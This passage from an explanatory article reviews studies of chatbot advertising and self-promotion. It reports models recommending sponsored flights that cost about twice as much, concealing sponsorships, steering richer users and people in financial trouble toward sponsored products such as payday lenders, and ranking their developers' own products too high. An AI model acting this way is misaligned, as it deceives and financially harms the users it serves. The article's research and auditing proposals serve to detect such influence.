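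The definition also covers a company that favours its own products and an outsider who manipulates the model without the company's help, for example through a persuasive product description. Qiu and Mei separate these cases from paid ads because the three need different responses: disclosure rules for paid ads, competition law for self-promotion and better security against outsiders.

Paid content can also reach a model through the tools it uses. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 servers that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and found evidence of advertising on 579. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads the servers returned carried an explicit sponsored label, and that label reaches the user only if the model includes it in its answer. The researchers propose putting the label in a separate data field, which the user's software could display regardless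 of what the model writes.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors. They described seven conflicts of interest and tested up to 23 models on them. In the main experiment, a flight-booking assistant could offer two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

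Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for four models across the seven conflicts. Ranges cover richer and poorer users and different levels of reasoning.

| What the model did | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 50% | 28% | 37% | 83% |
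| Brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 81–94% | 56–90% | 66–93% | 100% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 18–51% | 0–4% | 3–34% | 93–97% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | 81–99% | 95–100% | 65–74% | 35–38% |
| Left out an unfavourable price | 0–9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Solved a maths problem but also promoted a study service | 0% | 25% | 39% | 47% |
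| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | at least 60% | 0–1% | at least 60% | at least 60% |

The third to fifth rows count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. The figures are inexact because the paper's text and tables sometimes give different numbers. For Claude in the second row, the text gives 28% and 50%, both below the range in the table.

No model did well on every measure. Claude hardly ever described the sponsored flight in flattering terms, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok promoted sponsors most and disclosed sponsorships most often. An operator could fix the disclosure problem with ordinary software that labels every sponsored product, but a label would not make the expensive flight a better recommendation.

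The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. The average rate was 64.1% for users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% for those who seemed disadvantaged. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for privileged users was 74%. The paper gives both 27% and 0% for disadvantaged users, but only 0% fits the model's overall average of 37%. Richer users gain nothing from paying double for a similar flight, even if they can more easily afford it.

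Telling models to put the customer first did not always help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus became much less likely to recommend it, whether the instruction favoured the customer, favoured the company or gave both equal weight.

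### A replication with twelve models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer users, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

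The general finding held up, but the effect was weaker. Only three of the twelve models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. Most of the models were different from the original ones, and the result also depended on how the researchers classified the replies. They used GPT-4o to record which flight each reply recommended. When GPT-4o-mini classified the same replies from the open models, the average rate of sponsored recommendations rose from 47% to 71%.

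The results for the two repeated models only partly matched the original ones. In 79% of trials, GPT-4o brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another, which is within the original range of 66% to 92%. GPT-3.5 did so in 11%, compared with 73% to 86% originally. GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations was also lower, at 45% compared with the 71% that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original paper. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies.

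They present one close numerical match as support for the original study, but it probably means little. Wu and colleagues had varied the airline's commission and the user's wealth, then fitted a logistic regression. For a sponsored flight costing *c*ₛ, an alternative costing *c*ₙ, a user with wealth *w* and a commission rate *r*, the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight are

α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

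A larger β means the model gives more weight to the cost to the user, and a larger γ means it gives more weight to the company's commission. The constant α measures the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight apart from these two factors. For GPT-3.5, Maier and colleagues found an α of 0.81, close to the original 0.86.

Their 0.81 is in log-odds, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.81), or 69%. But the original values of α all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests they are already probabilities. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0.00. As log-odds, that would mean a 50% chance of recommending the sponsored flight, but Claude almost never recommended it with extended reasoning. If the original values are probabilities, the figures to compare are 69% and 86%. The two regressions also measured wealth and commission differently.

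In the replication's raw figures, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and 88–93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than five percentage points at any level of wealth. The difference between rich and poor users partly reflects whether they could afford the flight, since those with $500 could not.

Small errors in the software could have reversed the conclusions. In an early version, the classifying model ran out of space before it could answer, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%. In another version, the classifying model read the tested model's hidden reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and counted the sponsorship as disclosed, so nondisclosure appeared to occur in only 3% of cases.

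### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence of at most 30 tokens to the request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added instruction | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
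| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, reducing the rate to 1% or less in 11 of the 12 models and to 8% in the other. It was also much more effective than an instruction from the operator. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut the rate from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's request for a table cut it to zero.

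The table itself may have contributed little to the reduction, because the same sentence included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and nobody tested a table without that rule. The rule alone reduced the open models' average to 2.4%. The table made a clearer difference for GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials with the rule alone but never with both.

The remedy also suits flights better than most recommendations, because flights with similar schedules differ mainly in price. The cheapest novel about a lighthouse is not necessarily the best one. A reader could instead ask for a table of each novel's subject, publication date and number of ratings, followed by the book that best meets the reader's conditions. The table would make a poor choice easier to notice, but it would not show suitable books that the chatbot had left out.

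### Payday loans

The results for payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high costs, are more worrying. In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted them to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that comparison tables offer no protection here because a person in distress cannot shop around. They did not test this claim, since they tried the added sentences only on flights.

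The counts may also be too high. Software marked a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count too. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that, since even with no errors the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

The rate would still be very high after such a correction, and the original study also found that most models suggested the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus, given the same kind of instruction, suggested them in at most 1% of trials. A developer can therefore build a model that refuses to promote a harmful product without the user having to know the right sentence.

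### Do chatbots recommend their own developers?

A developer has an interest in promoting its own products even when nobody pays for a recommendation. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the three companies' products and those of competitors. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters. The researchers compared the rankings with the products' benchmark results, since a company's own model may deserve first place.

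The models ranked their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, which is equivalent to moving a product up one place in one out of every five rankings. The bias was present for all three companies and strongest for OpenAI.

A gap between a ranking and a benchmark can have other causes. Benchmarks may leave out price, speed or ease of use, so there could be good reasons for a model's ranking to differ from them. ChatGPT is also the most widely used chatbot, and its name presumably occurs very often in every developer's training data. It is therefore useful to check how rival models rank the same product. In the following invented example, the benchmarks would place an OpenAI product at an average position of 2.0.

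| Model doing the ranking | If every model favours the famous name | If only OpenAI's model favours it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Google | 1.8 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's model gives rankings that are 0.2 positions too generous in both columns, but only the last column indicates self-promotion. The same check helps distinguish self-promotion from merit, because a real advantage that the benchmarks miss should also show up in rival models' rankings.

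All three companies' models favoured their own products, which suggests that the products' shared fame is not the whole explanation. In a ranking of only three products, a preference common to all the models could not raise all three, because one can move up only if another moves down. It could if the list also included less famous competitors, which would then move down.

Even a preference found only in the company's own model could come from training exposure, since the company may train it on more text about its own products. Researchers could test this by telling the model that another company had made it. If its preference then moved to that company, its stated identity would be the likelier cause, but if the preference stayed the same, exposure would be more plausible. Researchers could also swap the names on two otherwise identical product descriptions, as Chu and Hou's skincare lists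 effectively did. If the preference followed the name, it could not be based on the product's described qualities.

### Finding hidden influence in a live chatbot

Wu, Maier and their colleagues instructed the models to favour a sponsor, so their experiments show what a deployed chatbot could do if its operator gave it such an instruction, not what ChatGPT or any other live product does. Without such an instruction, sponsorship may even count against a product. Pouryousef and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made AI agents less likely to choose an item.

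Users are unlikely to discover hidden influence on their own. Pouryousef and colleagues found that people often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers, even when the answer discloses them. Ordinary performance tests may miss it too. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to include ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust, but such measures cannot detect influence that people do not notice.

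A better test would compare answers with and without advertising. OpenAI lets people on the free plan switch ads off in exchange for lower usage limits and fewer features. Auditors could create new accounts, randomly assign them to have ads on or off, and send the same requests from each. They would have to switch memory off and confirm that both groups received the same model and tools, since differences in any of these could change the answers.

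The test would need many repeats because chatbots vary their lists. Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers without ads. The auditors would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 6,500 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%. These figures assume independent answers and a single brand chosen in advance.

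Even a perfect match between the groups would not rule out influence, because a company could favour its advertisers in everyone's answers. Auditors could check for this by recording how often a chatbot recommends a brand before, during and after an advertising campaign, compared with similar brands that do not advertise. But companies often advertise when they launch a product, and the chatbot could mention the brand more often because its web searches find press coverage of the launch. The test would be most convincing if the chatbot company started some campaigns at randomly chosen times, regardless of launches or news.

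Auditors could learn more from the company's own records than from any outside test. System prompts and logs would show any instruction to favour a sponsor, and records of search tool results would show any paid items that reached the model. A preference built in during training would not appear in either, so auditors would also need the example answers and scoring rules used in training. With access to the model, they could remove a suspected instruction or paid item, run the same requests again and measure the difference.
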